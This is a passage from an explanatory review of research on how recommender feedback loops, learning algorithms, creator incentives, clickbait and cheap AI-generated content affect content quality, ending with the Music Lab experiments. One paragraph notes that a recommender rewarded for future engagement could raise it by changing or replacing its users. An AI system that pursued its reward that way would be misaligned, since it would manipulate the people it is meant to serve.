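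The second difference is the inflow of engagement that doesn't depend on past popularity. In the two-item example at r = 2, suppose some adoptions come from users who try an item at random. If these make up 10% of all adoptions, the platform can still settle in a bad state where the better item has only about a 7% share. At 20%, the better item's share in that state rises to about 16%. Above roughly 23%, the bad state disappears and the better item always ends up well ahead.

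New posts provide this kind of inflow only if users see them. In Saeed and colleagues' fully connected network, users wrote thousands of new posts, but almost none entered a feed under popularity ranking. The quality of the inflow also matters. In Danenberg and Fudenberg's model, new stories are mostly false and move the platform towards its low-quality state.

The third difference is how much past popularity counts. Ravazzi and colleagues' model without quality rewards popularity proportionally, as a Pólya urn does, but it ends in a monopoly because only the most recent period counts. An urn that discounts old draws also ends in a monopoly.

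With some inflow, a short memory instead lets the platform leave the bad state. In the r = 2 example with 10% of adoptions from random trials, a platform that never discounts old adoptions can stay in the bad state forever, whereas one that does would eventually move to the good state and later return to the bad one.

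## Can a recommender get stuck by learning from its own choices?

A recommender can get stuck because it collects reactions only to the items it shows. After one unlucky trial, it can drop the better of two items and never collect the data that would correct the mistake. If users' tastes are fixed, showing other items from time to time, known as exploration, prevents this. If recommendations also change users' tastes or who visits the platform, ordinary exploration may not be enough.

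### Learning from self-selected data

Suppose 60% of users like item A when they see it and 50% like item B. An item's quality here is the probability that a user who sees it likes it. The recommender has neither number, so it shows each item once and then always shows the one with the higher share of likes.

A fails its trial and B succeeds with probability 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.2. A's average is then 0. B's average may fall later, but it can never reach 0 because B already has one like, so the recommender never shows A again. More data don't help because they are all about B. After a million displays, the recommender has an almost exact estimate of B's appeal but still only one reaction to A.

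The recommender can settle on B in other ways too. If both items fail and the recommender breaks ties at random, it settles permanently on the first item to get a like, which is B about 45% of the time. A can also succeed at first and then fall behind. By a rough calculation, the total chance of settling on B is about 36%.

In this example, an item's popularity doesn't affect how users react to it, so the lock-in comes entirely from missing data. De Pasquale and colleagues call the underlying problem exposure bias. If a log contains no reaction to an item, the user may have disliked it or never seen it. Models trained on such logs can underestimate niche items and creators who have had little exposure. They can also serve minority groups badly. Those users then engage less, which leaves the recommender with even less data about them.

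### What exploration costs

Suppose the recommender instead picks an item at random for 5% of displays. If it starts out stuck on B, it will have shown A about 100 times after 4,000 displays, and A's average will have a roughly 97% chance of being ahead by then. Once A is ahead, 2.5% of displays still show B, which means about one fewer like per 400 displays, compared with one fewer per ten when the recommender is stuck on B. The recommender can also explore less over time. If the chance of a random pick on the nth display is 1/n, the number of random picks still grows without limit, but the likes lost to them per display shrink to zero.

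Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025), in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, analyse a recommender that explores less when the estimated appeal of items differs more. It shows each item with probability proportional to e^(*a* × estimated appeal), so a higher *a* means less exploration. With correct estimates in the two-item example, the recommender shows A 99.3% of the time if *a* is 50, but 62% of the time if *a* is 5.

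The lower value of a is much safer after a bad start. If A's estimate is 0 and B's is 0.5, a recommender with a = 5 still shows A in 7.6% of displays. With a = 50, it shows A in about one of every 72 billion displays.

Lankireddy and colleagues use stochastic approximation to prove that this recommender's estimates converge to the user's true tastes if those tastes are fixed and there are as many items as item attributes. The theorem covers both values of a, but with a = 50 the recovery would take longer than a human lifetime.

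### When tastes follow the feed

A recommender can also change the tastes it is trying to learn. Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, study a system that scores each item by how well its features match the user's. A score of zero means a predicted 50% chance of a like. In their model, users like items with positive scores more often than the system predicts, and items with negative scores less often. For a moderately sensitive user, a predicted 62% chance of a like becomes an actual 79%, and a predicted 38% becomes 21%. The effect nearly disappears for strong preferences, where a predicted 88.1% becomes only 88.6%.

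When a user likes more items than the system predicted, the system raises the score, but the user's actual taste rises too, so the gap never closes. Kalimeris and colleagues prove that, on average, the user's estimated preferences get stronger with every update, provided the items differ along every feature the system tracks. The only fixed point is a user with a 50% chance of liking each item, and preferences that start anywhere else move away from it. If the features are also uncorrelated and equally scaled, every positive score rises and every negative score falls.

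Even without a stable fixed point, the predictions can come to change so slowly that an observer would probably conclude that the user's taste had settled. With a single item that has one feature, and a step size of 1, the predicted chance for the same user rises from 62% to 73% in about three rounds. It then takes about 50 more rounds to reach 88% and about 8,000 more to reach 95%.

In simulations with movie and song ratings, the more strongly a recommender favoured the highest scores, the faster its recommendations narrowed. Updating the estimates more slowly kept recommendations more varied. However, the theorem holds for any step size, so slower updating delays amplification but doesn't reverse it. The system also found rare items for users inclined to like them, even when those items made up only 0.1% of the pool. This helps someone with an unusual hobby, but it also helps someone find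 objectionable material.

Kalimeris and colleagues also ran a three-week test at Facebook with about 37,000 users in each group, all of whom had been seeing many videos with borderline nudity. Cutting those videos' ranking scores by 90% reduced users' exposure to them and raised likes, comments and other interactions by up to 2%. This suggests that the recommender had been showing more of the videos than users wanted. The test doesn't show that the recommender had amplified users' tastes, because lower scores would reduce exposure even if tastes had never changed. Neither the model nor the test measures content quality, and in the model a taste for careful science videos would grow in the same way as a taste for nonsense.

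Lankireddy and colleagues make a different assumption, which is that users' tastes move towards whatever the recommender shows them. Take a simple case with two items at opposite ends of a scale, at −1 and +1, and a user whose taste is at ψ. Once the recommender has learned this taste, the average position of the items it shows is tanh(aψ), so the drift of the taste is proportional to:

tanh(aψ) − ψ

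The slope of this expression at zero is a − 1. If a is below 1, the user's taste returns to the middle and the recommender shows both items equally often. If a is above 1, the user's taste moves away from the middle towards a stable steady state on one side or the other. At a = 2, these steady states are at about −0.96 and +0.96, where the recommender shows the favoured item 98% of the time. A user who starts near the middle can end up on either side by chance.

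The recommender estimates the user's taste correctly at all of these steady states. Accurate predictions therefore can't rule out that a recommender has changed its users' tastes.

The two models give different results for exploration because they rest on different assumptions about how users react to unwelcome recommendations. In Lankireddy and colleagues' model, seeing an item from the other end of the scale moves the user back towards the middle, so enough exploration prevents polarisation. In Kalimeris and colleagues' model, seeing such an item makes the user dislike it more. The more accurate assumption probably differs between, say, music and politics.

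### When the audience changes

The mix of people on a platform can change even if nobody's tastes do. Shah, Blanchet and Johari (2018), in *Bandit Learning with Positive Externalities*, study a platform where satisfied users attract others like them. Each new user is a fan of one item and can like only that item, but the recommender can't tell which item it is. A fan of item A arrives with a probability proportional to (A's likes so far + a starting value)^α, where α is the strength of the effect. An item's quality is the chance that a fan who sees it likes it.

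Suppose these chances are 0.6 for A and 0.5 for B, α is 1 and both starting values are 1. If B has ten likes and A has none, the next user is a fan of B with probability 11/12. Showing B then earns a like 46% of the time, and showing A only 5%. These rates are correct for the current audience, but a platform full of A's fans would get more likes than one full of B's fans.

The upper confidence bound method, a standard method of exploration, fails when the audience changes in this way. It adds a bonus to each item's average, with larger bonuses for items it has shown less often. With a fixed audience, its regret, the total likes lost compared with always showing the best item, grows only logarithmically with the number of users. With a changing audience, a failed trial of A lowers its average while B's likes bring in more fans of B, so later trials of A are more likely to fail. Shah and colleagues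 prove that, with positive probability, the best item never gets a like.

| Method | Growth of regret with T users, α below 1 | α = 1 | α above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | T^(1−α) × (ln T)^α | (ln T)² | (ln T)^α |
| Upper confidence bound | T | T | T |
| Random trials, then commit to one item | At least T^(1−α) × (ln T)^(α/(1−α)) | At least a power of T | T |

In the trial-offer markets of the previous section, a better item could always recover when the popularity effect was weaker than proportional (α < 1). When a recommender learns from its own choices, a better item can fail to recover even under that condition, because the recommender stops showing it.

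Shah and colleagues' solution is balanced exploration. The recommender keeps showing whichever item has the fewest likes until every item reaches a target number, then commits to the item that needed the fewest displays. In the example, this keeps the audience about evenly split, so A gets a like on 30% of its displays and B on 25%. A needs about 333 displays to reach 100 likes and B needs about 400, and the recommender commits to A in roughly 93% of runs. With this method, regret is close to the best possible for every α.

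Even the best method loses more than it would with a fixed audience. At α = 1, a recommender needs about ln T likes on each item to identify the best one, and the fans that the other items attract in the meantime keep arriving long afterwards. Together these give the (ln T)² in the table. Shah and colleagues note that the effect might fade if later arrivals forget the past.

A recommender that optimises for long-term value could deliberately change its audience. Suppose it is given the true qualities of A and B, and B starts ten likes ahead, as above. Showing only A will eventually collect more likes than showing only B, but by a rough calculation it will be behind for nearly the first 700 users. A recommender that maximises immediate likes would never switch to A.

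Reinforcement learning can in principle train a recommender to accept such short-term losses. De Pasquale and colleagues wrote in 2026 that these methods were still largely experimental and not yet widely deployed, partly because data on long-term outcomes are sparse and arrive late. Their effect on users is also unclear. If the reward is future engagement, a recommender can increase it as much by changing or replacing its users as by serving them better.

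### Users who learn from likes

Users also learn from the platform's reactions. Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021), in *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, tested whether likes affect posting in the way that food affects how fast a laboratory animal presses a lever. When rewards come at a higher rate, people miss more of them by waiting, so they should post again sooner.

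The analysis covered over a million posts by 4,168 people on Instagram and three forums about men's fashion, women's fashion and gardening. When a user's estimated reward rate was high rather than low, the gap before their next post was 18% shorter on Instagram, a reduction of about eight hours. On the forums, it was 8%, 16% and 18% shorter. For about 70% of Instagram users, a model with reward learning explained the timing of posts better than one without it.

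Likes and posting could both rise for another reason, such as a holiday with a lot to photograph. Lindström and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which 176 people posted memes for 25 minutes. Each post received 0–9 likes in one half of the session and 10–19 in the other. The gaps between posts were 10.9% longer when posts received 0–9 likes. This is good evidence that likes make people post more often, but the effect is modest given that the higher range gave more than three times as many likes on average.

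In *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media*, Turner, Gunschera and colleagues (2026) found that a mix of reward learning and habit described the behaviour of 2,696 Twitter users better than reward learning alone. Habit was somewhat stronger among frequent posters, so the people who supply the most content may be slower to adjust when the number of likes they get changes.

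Both studies concern how often people post, and neither measures the quality of the posts. Lindström and colleagues mention an earlier study in which users whose posts received negative evaluations went on to write worse ones. Simple reward learning would predict an improvement, so a platform can't assume that downvotes teach people to write better.

Feedback can also change what people post. *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues, 2021) used a text classifier to identify outrage in 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users. When the likes and shares for a user's outraged tweets doubled, the user expressed 2–3% more outrage on the next day they tweeted. This estimate accounts for how much the user tweeted, their follower count and the feedback on their other tweets. Two experiments with 240 people in a simulated Twitter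 environment also found that positive feedback made later outrage more likely.

Brady and colleagues argue that this small effect could add up over time and across a network. But for users' learning alone to sustain a spiral, a 2–3% rise in outrage would have to double the feedback again, which seems very unlikely. Recent feedback also had less effect on people who had been tweeting for longer, which suggests that the response levels off. A larger effect would probably depend on the ranking algorithm, new users copying what they see, or creators who plan around the algorithm. Outrage is also not a measure of quality, since both angry and calm posts can be accurate or false.

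### Choosing where to post

The same kind of learning can determine which platform people use. In *The social dilemma of online segregation* (Banisch, Jacob and colleagues, 2026), users belong to two camps with fixed opinions and favour platforms that have rewarded them in the past. Their reward is a weighted average of approval, which is highest among people who agree with them, and diversity, which is highest on an evenly mixed platform.

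Suppose diversity has a weight of 0.7. Everyone gets a reward of 0.3 if the camps use separate platforms, and 0.7 on average if they share one evenly. But a user who moves alone to the other camp's platform finds only disapproval and gets −0.3. Separation can therefore persist even though everyone would prefer to mix.

| Weight on diversity | Stable outcomes with two platforms |
|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.64 | Separate platforms only |
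| 0.64 to 0.79 | Separate platforms, or one large mixed platform and a small one-sided one |
| 0.79 to 0.875 | One large mixed platform and a small one-sided one |
| Above 0.875 | Two evenly mixed platforms |

In the second range, identical users with the same starting expectations can reach either outcome by chance. Banisch and colleagues found similar behaviour in simulations with five platforms and 1,000 users. Separation lasted until the weight on diversity rose to about 0.76, while a large mixed platform survived until the weight fell below about 0.6. Separation broke down at a lower weight when users chose platforms more randomly, much as exploration can help a recommender move away from a wrong item it has settled on.

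These outcomes concern segregation and user satisfaction, not content quality, because opinions in the model are neither true nor false. Users also gradually discount their old experiences, so the lock-in may be temporary, as on a feed that discounts old engagement. The simulations ran for 4,000 rounds, too few to show how long the lock-in would last.

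## Do learning algorithms discourage creators from making good content?

Learning algorithms can discourage creators from making good content if the platform is slow to learn who makes it and creators care mainly about the near future. The recommenders in the previous section chose among items whose quality never changed, but real creators decide how much work to put into each new post based on how soon and how strongly the platform will reward it. A platform that can judge a post before showing it widely can reward good work sooner, but if it judges by engagement, it also rewards clickbait.

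### Why effort falls over time

*Incentivizing High-Quality Content in Online Recommender Systems* (Hu, Jagadeesan and colleagues, 2023) studies creators who each make one new item per period. An item's quality is the effort p its creator puts into it, which costs the creator pᶜ, where c is at least 1. In each period the platform recommends one creator, who earns 1. The others earn nothing but still bear the cost of their effort. A reward that comes one period later is worth only d times as much to creators, where the discount factor d is between 0 and 1.

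The platform chooses before it knows how good the new items are, so it relies on each creator's past items. With Hedge, it adds up how much users would have valued those items and picks a creator with probability proportional to e^(η × total), where η is the learning rate. EXP3 uses the same rule but estimates the totals, because the platform sees reactions only to the items it recommended. Hu and colleagues analyse versions of both for users with different tastes. Both versions explore by picking a creator at random in a fraction γ of periods.

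The standard learning rate shrinks over time, roughly like 1/√t, so that a few unusual results don't mislead the platform. But then each new item also has less effect on later recommendations. Hu and colleagues prove that with Hedge, effort in period t of T can be no higher than:

[η(1 − γ) × d(1 − dᵀ⁻ᵗ)/(1 − d)]^(1/(c − 1))

Here η is the learning rate in the next period. Suppose a creator raises the effort on one item from zero to p. This raises the chance of a recommendation in each later period by at most η(1 − γ)p, so the discounted gains add up to at most η(1 − γ)p × d(1 − dᵀ⁻ᵗ)/(1 − d). A creator wouldn't choose p if pᶜ exceeded these gains, so pᶜ can be at most this large. Dividing both sides by p and taking the (c − 1)th root gives the bound.

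With a learning rate of 1/√t, γ = 0.1, d = 0.9, c = 2 and a very long horizon, the bound is about 8.1/√t, so effort in period 10,000 is at most about 0.08. Actual effort could be much lower. By a rough calculation, two identical creators who match each other's effort would each choose about 1/√t, or about 0.01 in period 10,000.

Earlier sections explained that a platform's recommendations settle down because the learning algorithm's steps shrink. The shrinking steps also remove creators' reason to work hard, because once the recommendations have nearly settled, one more good post hardly changes them.

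How quickly this happens depends on creators' patience:

| Period | Upper bound on effort, d = 0.9 | d = 0.99 | d = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.81 | 8.9 | 90 |
| 10,000 | 0.08 | 0.89 | 9.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.008 | 0.09 | 0.90 |

An effort of 1 cancels out the gain from one recommendation, so the bound tells us little while it is far above 1. For someone who posts daily, d = 0.9 means valuing earnings a month from now at 4% of today's, which seems too impatient for a person building a career. With d = 0.99 the figure is 74%, and the bound takes more than 20 years of daily posts to fall below 1. The theorem therefore allows patient creators to work hard for a long time, but it doesn't show that they do.

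The bound for EXP3 is looser. With two creators and the same values as before, it is about 2.2 in period 10,000 and falls below 1 only after about 236,000 periods. EXP3 is closer to what real platforms can do, but the theorem gives a firm prediction for it only in the long run.

Hu and colleagues point out that raising the learning rate, which looks like an easy fix, may leave no equilibrium in which all creators follow the same fixed plan.

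### Withholding recommendations

Their own remedy is to stop recommending, permanently, any creator whose item falls below a set standard. The standard has to be low enough that creators prefer to meet it. Suppose there are P creators, so each one who stays gets a recommendation with probability 1/P. A creator who skips the effort once saves pᶜ immediately, but from the next period on loses 1/P − pᶜ per period. The two are equal when pᶜ = d/P, so the highest workable standard is just under:

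(d/P)^(1/c)

With d = 0.9 and c = 2, the standard is 0.67 for two creators, 0.30 for ten and 0.09 for a hundred. Every creator meets it in every period except the last, when they have no later periods to lose. With ten creators, the standard of 0.30 is higher than Hedge alone could achieve after period 729.

The standard falls as the number of creators grows because they all share one audience. Hu and colleagues therefore also design a rule that gives each creator a separate standard and, if useful, a separate audience. In the simplest version, one creator gets every user, and effort rises to 0.95 however many others are waiting. Splitting the audience gives users content closer to their tastes but reduces each creator's reward. With two equally common tastes and c = 2, splitting never does better than having a single creator aim at the average taste. With c = 3, it does better once the tastes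 are far enough apart, because the smaller reward reduces effort less than it does when c = 2.

These results assume that creators plan all their content before the first period, so they can't relax after a lucky start or give up after a bad one. This assumption probably matters most under Hedge, where extra effort earns little for a creator who is already far ahead or far behind. A creator facing the fixed standard would weigh effort against reward in nearly the same way each period, even if free to reconsider. Hu and colleagues leave the study of creators who adapt for future work. They also assume that creators lose nothing by switching to a different kind of content.

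The remedy also requires the platform to measure the quality of every item without error, including items it didn't recommend. If it wrongly rated 1% of good items as bad, it would remove 63% of hard-working creators within 100 periods. Permanent removal also does little to deter creators who can open new accounts. Hu and colleagues haven't extended the rule to platforms that get reactions only to the items they recommend.

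### Paying for quality with attention

The delay in Hu and colleagues' model arises because the platform must choose whom to recommend before it can judge an item. Chen, Li and Preuss (2026), in *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms*, assume that the platform knows each item's quality before deciding how many people will see it. They argue that platforms approximate this by testing new posts on small random groups of viewers. In their model, the platform also commits to its rule in advance, so creators know that good work will bring exposure.

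In their model, quality is a creator's ability multiplied by effort. Creators want exposure for its own sake or for the money it brings from outside the platform. This fits a forecast they cite that US social media creators will get 59% of their 2026 revenue from sponsored content and only about 24% from platform payments. The platform earns money from advertisements, which viewers tolerate only if the rest of the feed is good enough.

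Suppose the platform knows everyone's type and a creator is willing to put in effort equal to the fraction of viewers reached. The creator's ability is 0.8, so quality is 0.8 times effort. Half the viewers are keen and value each unit of quality at 3, while the other half value it at 1. A viewer's gain is the value of the item minus 1 for watching it. If the platform shows the item only to the keen half, effort is 0.5 and quality is 0.4, so each keen viewer gains 0.2. If it shows the item to everyone, quality doubles to 0.8. Keen viewers then gain 1.4 each while the others lose 0.2, and the average gain across all viewers rises from 0.1 to 0.6.

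Chen and colleagues call these unwelcome recommendations attention subsidies. A poorly matched post can therefore be part of a system that raises quality. Less interested viewers tolerate it as long as the rest of their feed makes up for the loss.

The same arithmetic produces an "attention cliff." In the example, a creator with an ability below 0.5 should get no audience, but one slightly above 0.5 should get everyone. In the full model, creators of middling ability get subsidies only from viewers interested in their category. The most able may also get attention from people who don't care about the topic.

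In Chen and colleagues' model, creators put in less effort when the platform doesn't know their abilities or how much viewers value quality. The platform also includes fewer creators, and small categories may disappear. This loss comes from missing information about people, whereas the loss in Hu and colleagues' model comes from delay. Chen and colleagues' model has no learning over time, so it can't show whether a platform would find the best rule or get stuck with a worse one.

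### Clickbait and quality

A platform that tests posts on viewers mostly measures engagement, which creators can raise in ways that take less effort than improving their work. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models creators who choose how much work to put into quality, which benefits the user, and how much to put into gaming, which harms the user (a sensational headline, for example). Both raise engagement, and the platform recommends the most engaging item that the user is still willing to consume.

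In a simple case of their model, engagement is quality plus gaming (such as clickbait), and the user's benefit is quality minus gaming. A unit of quality takes 1 unit of effort, and a unit of gaming takes k units, where k is less than 1. Two creators compete for a recommendation worth 1 unit of effort. Creators can increase engagement with the least effort by adding as much gaming as the user will tolerate, which is an amount equal to the item's quality. Higher-quality items therefore contain more gaming.

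Neither creator can settle on a fixed level of effort, because the other could win by doing slightly more. In equilibrium each picks a total spend at random between 0 and 1. The average quality of the item the user consumes is then:

0.67/(1 + k)

This is 0.67 when gaming is free and 0.44 when it costs half as much as quality. More expensive gaming lowers quality because creators still need to game to compete, which leaves them less money for quality. Immorlica and colleagues prove that this holds generally for their linear example when all users have the same tolerance for gaming. They conclude that publishing a ranking algorithm, which makes gaming cheaper, could improve the quality users consume.

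That conclusion assumes that gaming continues to take less effort than quality. If k rose above 1 in the example, creators would drop gaming entirely and average quality would return to 0.67, so a strong enough crackdown works even though a weak one does harm. Higher quality also doesn't make users better off here, because creators add clickbait until the user's benefit is zero, whatever k is.

Users can be better off with random recommendations than with engagement ranking. Suppose an item made with no effort gives users a benefit of 1, and adding clickbait takes no effort. Under random recommendations, creators have no reason to add quality or clickbait, and users get a benefit of 1. Under engagement ranking, average quality is 0.67, but clickbait reduces users' benefit to zero.

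Quality can fall much further when users differ widely in how much clickbait they tolerate, because each creator then aims at one group and invests only as much as that group's attention is worth. Immorlica and colleagues construct cases with free gaming and N groups where average quality is at most 1/N, compared with 0.67 if the platform ranked by quality. With enough groups, ranking by engagement can even produce less engagement than ranking by quality, because the content is so poor.

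Their evidence that clickbait and quality go together is weak. They used survey data from 1,730 Twitter users, who rated how angry each tweet's author seemed in their feeds. Angrier tweets had slightly more likes, with a rank correlation of 0.13 in the personalised feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. The correlation was not significant for non-political tweets in the chronological feed. But they used likes, a form of engagement, as the measure of quality, so the test shows only that anger and popularity go together.

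### When users stop looking for quality

Users in these models do little except accept or reject what the platform offers. In *An Attention Economy Model of Co-Evolution Between Content Quality and Audience Selectivity*, Chujyo, Okada and colleagues (2026) let users decide whether to look for good content. They define quality as the share of creators who choose high effort. Active users put effort into searching and watch good items first, while passive users watch a random selection. Creators get the same reward for every view, so only active users give them a reason to work harder. Users and creators both gradually move towards whichever behaviour has been working better for them.

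Let m be the number of items per period, σ the fraction of them that each user watches, B the extra benefit of a good item over a poor one, and C the search cost. Good content always disappears if:

mσ(1 − σ)B < C

The left side is the most a user can gain from searching. Searching achieves little if almost no items are good, and it is unnecessary if nearly all of them are. The gain is greatest when the share of good items equals σ, which is just enough to fill an active user's time. If even that gain is smaller than the cost of searching, users stop searching, and creators then stop trying to make good items.

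Creators' pay doesn't appear in this condition, so higher pay can't prevent the collapse. On a large platform, where each user watches a tiny fraction of the items, quality collapses if the search cost exceeds the number of items a user watches times the extra benefit of a good one.

One of Chujyo and colleagues' simulations has 20 creators and 100 users who each watch half the items. A view is worth B to a creator, and the effort of making good content costs C. With B = 1 and C = 10, users' searching can earn a creator at most 5, which is less than the cost of effort, so quality collapses from any starting point. With B = 3 and C = 2, the platform can settle with 93% of creators making good content. Only about 4% of users need to be active to sustain this, because all their views go to good items and a view is worth a lot compared with the cost of effort.

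However, the collapsed state is stable in both cases. If good content is rare enough, searching for it isn't worthwhile, and creators don't make more of it because nobody is searching. In the second case, users who start out passive begin to search only if more than about 7% of creators are making good content. Chujyo and colleagues conclude that sustaining quality depends more on incentives than on the starting point. That is reasonable for a platform that is already doing well, but not for one that has collapsed.

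The trap resembles the one in Danenberg and Fudenberg's model, where users stop sharing once true stories become rare. The model may also understate how hard it is to search, since an active user spends the same effort to find every good item whether there are many or few. If rare items were harder to find, a platform could collapse from a higher starting level.

### What cheap AI-generated content changes

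Generative AI lowers the cost of making an item, but whether a creator benefits from using it depends on their revenue. In the model in *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (2026), a human-made item has a quality of 1 and a fixed cost, while an AI-generated one costs a fraction of that and may be better or worse. If the AI version has 70% of the quality at 10% of the cost, and revenue is proportional to quality, a creator makes more profit with AI unless the human-made item would earn more than three times its cost. The least successful creators should therefore switch first.

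The book market broadly fits this pattern. Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*, found that monthly book releases on Amazon tripled between 2022 and late 2025, and that more than half of 2025 releases contained AI text. They measured quality mainly by usage, such as the number of ratings a book received. Books with AI text did worse on average, but most of the gap came from differences between the writers who used AI and those who didn't. An earlier version of the paper, *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, found that just over a third of the gap remained when comparing books by the same author.

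Average quality fell, yet readers gained slightly. Because there were so many more books, the number of moderately popular ones rose, and readers could ignore the rest. The earlier version put the gain at about 7% of consumer surplus (the value readers get from books beyond what they pay) in 2025, while the newer one describes it only as modest. Both versions calculate the gain from a model of demand that leaves out the effort of searching through three times as many books. That effort drives the collapse that Chujyo and colleagues describe, and they tentatively suggest that generative AI could increase it.

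*Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined the full text of 14,419 self-published novels sold on Amazon and matched them to daily sales. Authors who were active before the generative AI boom released more books than before, and their output of books without AI text stayed stable. But they may be earning less from each book.

| Detected AI text | Share of books | Share of sales | Share of revenue |
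|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% |
| Up to 25% | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| More than 25% | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% |

Books with substantial AI text made up only 10% of the best-selling 5%. But their share of quarterly sales rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% in the second quarter of 2026, so buyers don't simply ignore them.

Chakrabarty and colleagues also report that the catalogue grew 38-fold while quarterly revenue grew only 9-fold. This comparison exaggerates the growth in new books because their sample includes only books published since January 2023. The catalogue would have grown about 13-fold by early 2026 even if the number of new books each quarter had stayed constant. They provide better evidence by comparing revenue from each book's first 90 days on sale, including pre-orders. For books without AI text that sold at least one copy, average revenue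 fell between 2023 and 2025 in seven of eight genres. It rose 35% in fantasy and horror, where AI text appeared last and was least common.

The pattern is consistent with AI books taking sales from human authors, but doesn't prove it, because genres differ in other ways and readers' tastes may have changed. It is also compatible with Reimers and Waldfogel's finding, since authors can keep publishing while earning less per book. If the lower earnings last, the models above predict that authors will put less effort into each book, but neither study measures effort.

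Displacement is clearer in image markets. Goldberg and Lam (2025) estimated that generative AI crowded out images made without it, while the quality and variety of images both produced and sold increased. Buyers benefited, but human illustrators lost business, which a measure of average quality would not capture.

AI can also change how hard people work on items they still make themselves. In *Better Technology, Worse Motivation*, Chen, Gong and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with professional illustrators. AI assistance sped up the early stages but made further effort much less rewarding, and a significant number of the illustrators chose to save time and accept a worse final image. Their effort fell because it improved the work less, whereas in Hu and colleagues' model effort falls because the platform is slow to reward it.

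Evidence from social media concerns discussion more than professional work. *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media* (2025) reports an experiment with 680 people in the United States on a purpose-built discussion platform. Participants with AI assistance produced more content, but other participants sometimes reacted more negatively, so more activity didn't reliably mean a better discussion.

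If a platform tries to enforce a minimum quality, the effect of AI depends on who can meet that standard. Under Hu and colleagues' rule, if the number of creators who meet it grew from 10 to 100, the highest workable standard would fall from 0.30 to 0.09, because each creator would get a tenth as much exposure. The standard could be higher if AI also made good work easier to produce. If the newcomers' work fell short, the platform would stop recommending them.

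Two other models examine paying creators to keep human work worthwhile. *Strategic Content Creation with GenAI* (2025) considers a platform that generates its own content from creators' work, which could draw attention away from them and give them less reason to invest in quality. The platform can share the resulting revenue with creators who let it use their work. In *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (Chaimanowong, 2026), unregulated AI content can lower both user engagement and the platform's profit. Compensating creators brings back some high-value human work without the platform having to detect which items AI produced.

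## What do experiments and real platforms show?

Experiments show that early popularity affects what people choose, but better items usually recover if people can still see them. Evidence from real feeds is harder to interpret because researchers changed only some users' feeds while the rest of the platform stayed the same. None of these studies shows whether a whole platform can settle at more than one level of content quality.

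### Parallel copies of one market

In the Music Lab experiment, Salganik, Dodds and Watts ran several copies of one music site at the same time (*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, 2006). The 14,341 participants, most of them teenagers and young adults in the United States, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download any they liked. One-fifth saw only the names of bands and songs. The rest, split evenly among eight "worlds", also saw how often earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. All download counts started at zero.

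The researchers ran the experiment twice, with about 700 people per world each time. The first time, songs appeared in a grid in random order. The second time, each world listed its most downloaded songs first. The researchers measured a song's quality by its share of downloads among people who saw no download counts.

Downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than in the group without counts. The hits also differed from world to world. Some variation was inevitable, because a typical song got only about 17 downloads per world in the first experiment. To allow for this, Salganik and colleagues repeatedly split the group without counts into random halves and measured how much a song's market share differed between them. The differences between worlds were larger. Both the inequality and the differences between worlds grew when the site ranked songs by popularity. The best songs rarely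 did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

It is less clear whether these differences would have lasted. Salganik and colleagues noted that their measures of inequality and unpredictability were fairly stable by the end, so more participants would probably not have changed the results much. van de Rijt (2019), in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, reached a different conclusion by comparing the first and second halves of the downloads in each world. The table shows how closely the songs' ranking by downloads matched their ranking by quality, averaged over the eight worlds, where 1 is a perfect match.

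| Order of songs | First half of downloads | Second half of downloads | Second half, if people saw no counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Most downloaded first | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.75 |

When songs appeared in random order, the second half of downloads matched quality almost as well as downloads made without seeing any counts. When popular songs appeared first, about a third of the original gap remained. In one of those worlds, the match got worse, falling from 0.52 to 0.46. There, a song that did not do especially well elsewhere stayed ahead of the song that won in all seven other worlds. Van de Rijt could not tell whether this was lock-in or noise.

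The two analyses are compatible because they measure different things. Songs can rank in the same order across worlds even if the top song's lead varies. Salganik and colleagues also counted every download since the start, so early differences still affected their measure after people's choices had changed.

*Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues, 2012) helps explain the recovery. It reanalysed the Music Lab data and concluded that popularity affected which songs people sampled but not whether they downloaded a song after hearing it. This supports the trial-offer model, which assumes the same. A popular but weak song therefore loses many of the listeners its popularity attracts.

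### When the worse item starts ahead

Salganik and Watts ran a stricter test in a 2008 follow-up, giving worse songs a large lead to see whether the lead would last. After a start-up period in two of the worlds, they reversed the download counts, so the most popular song appeared at the bottom of the list with the lowest count and the least popular at the top with the highest.

The reversal put a worse song ahead of a better one in 20 of the 24 pairs whose counts were swapped. According to van de Rijt's reanalysis, the better song gained on the worse one in all 20 pairs. In one world, the second half of participants after the reversal downloaded the original top song 75 times and the song that had taken its place 74 times. In the other world, the counts were 99 and 58. The experiment ended before the recovery was complete.

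For the worse item to keep its share, new users must choose it at least as often as earlier users did. If it has 90% of past choices, for example, it needs at least 90% of the next ones. In the terms of the urn models, the drift of its share must not be negative. van de Rijt checked this condition in several earlier experiments:

| Task | Share of earlier choices for the promoted option | Share of later choices for it |
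|---|---|---|
| Matching the lengths of lines, everyone else wrong | 100% | 37% |
| The same task, with one other person right | 87.5% | 9% |
| Guessing which urn a ball came from, large wrong majority | 90% | 77% |
| The same task, smaller wrong majority | 64% | 57% |
| Signing one of two petitions | 99% | 52% |
| Donating to one of two crowdfunding projects | 80% | 66% |

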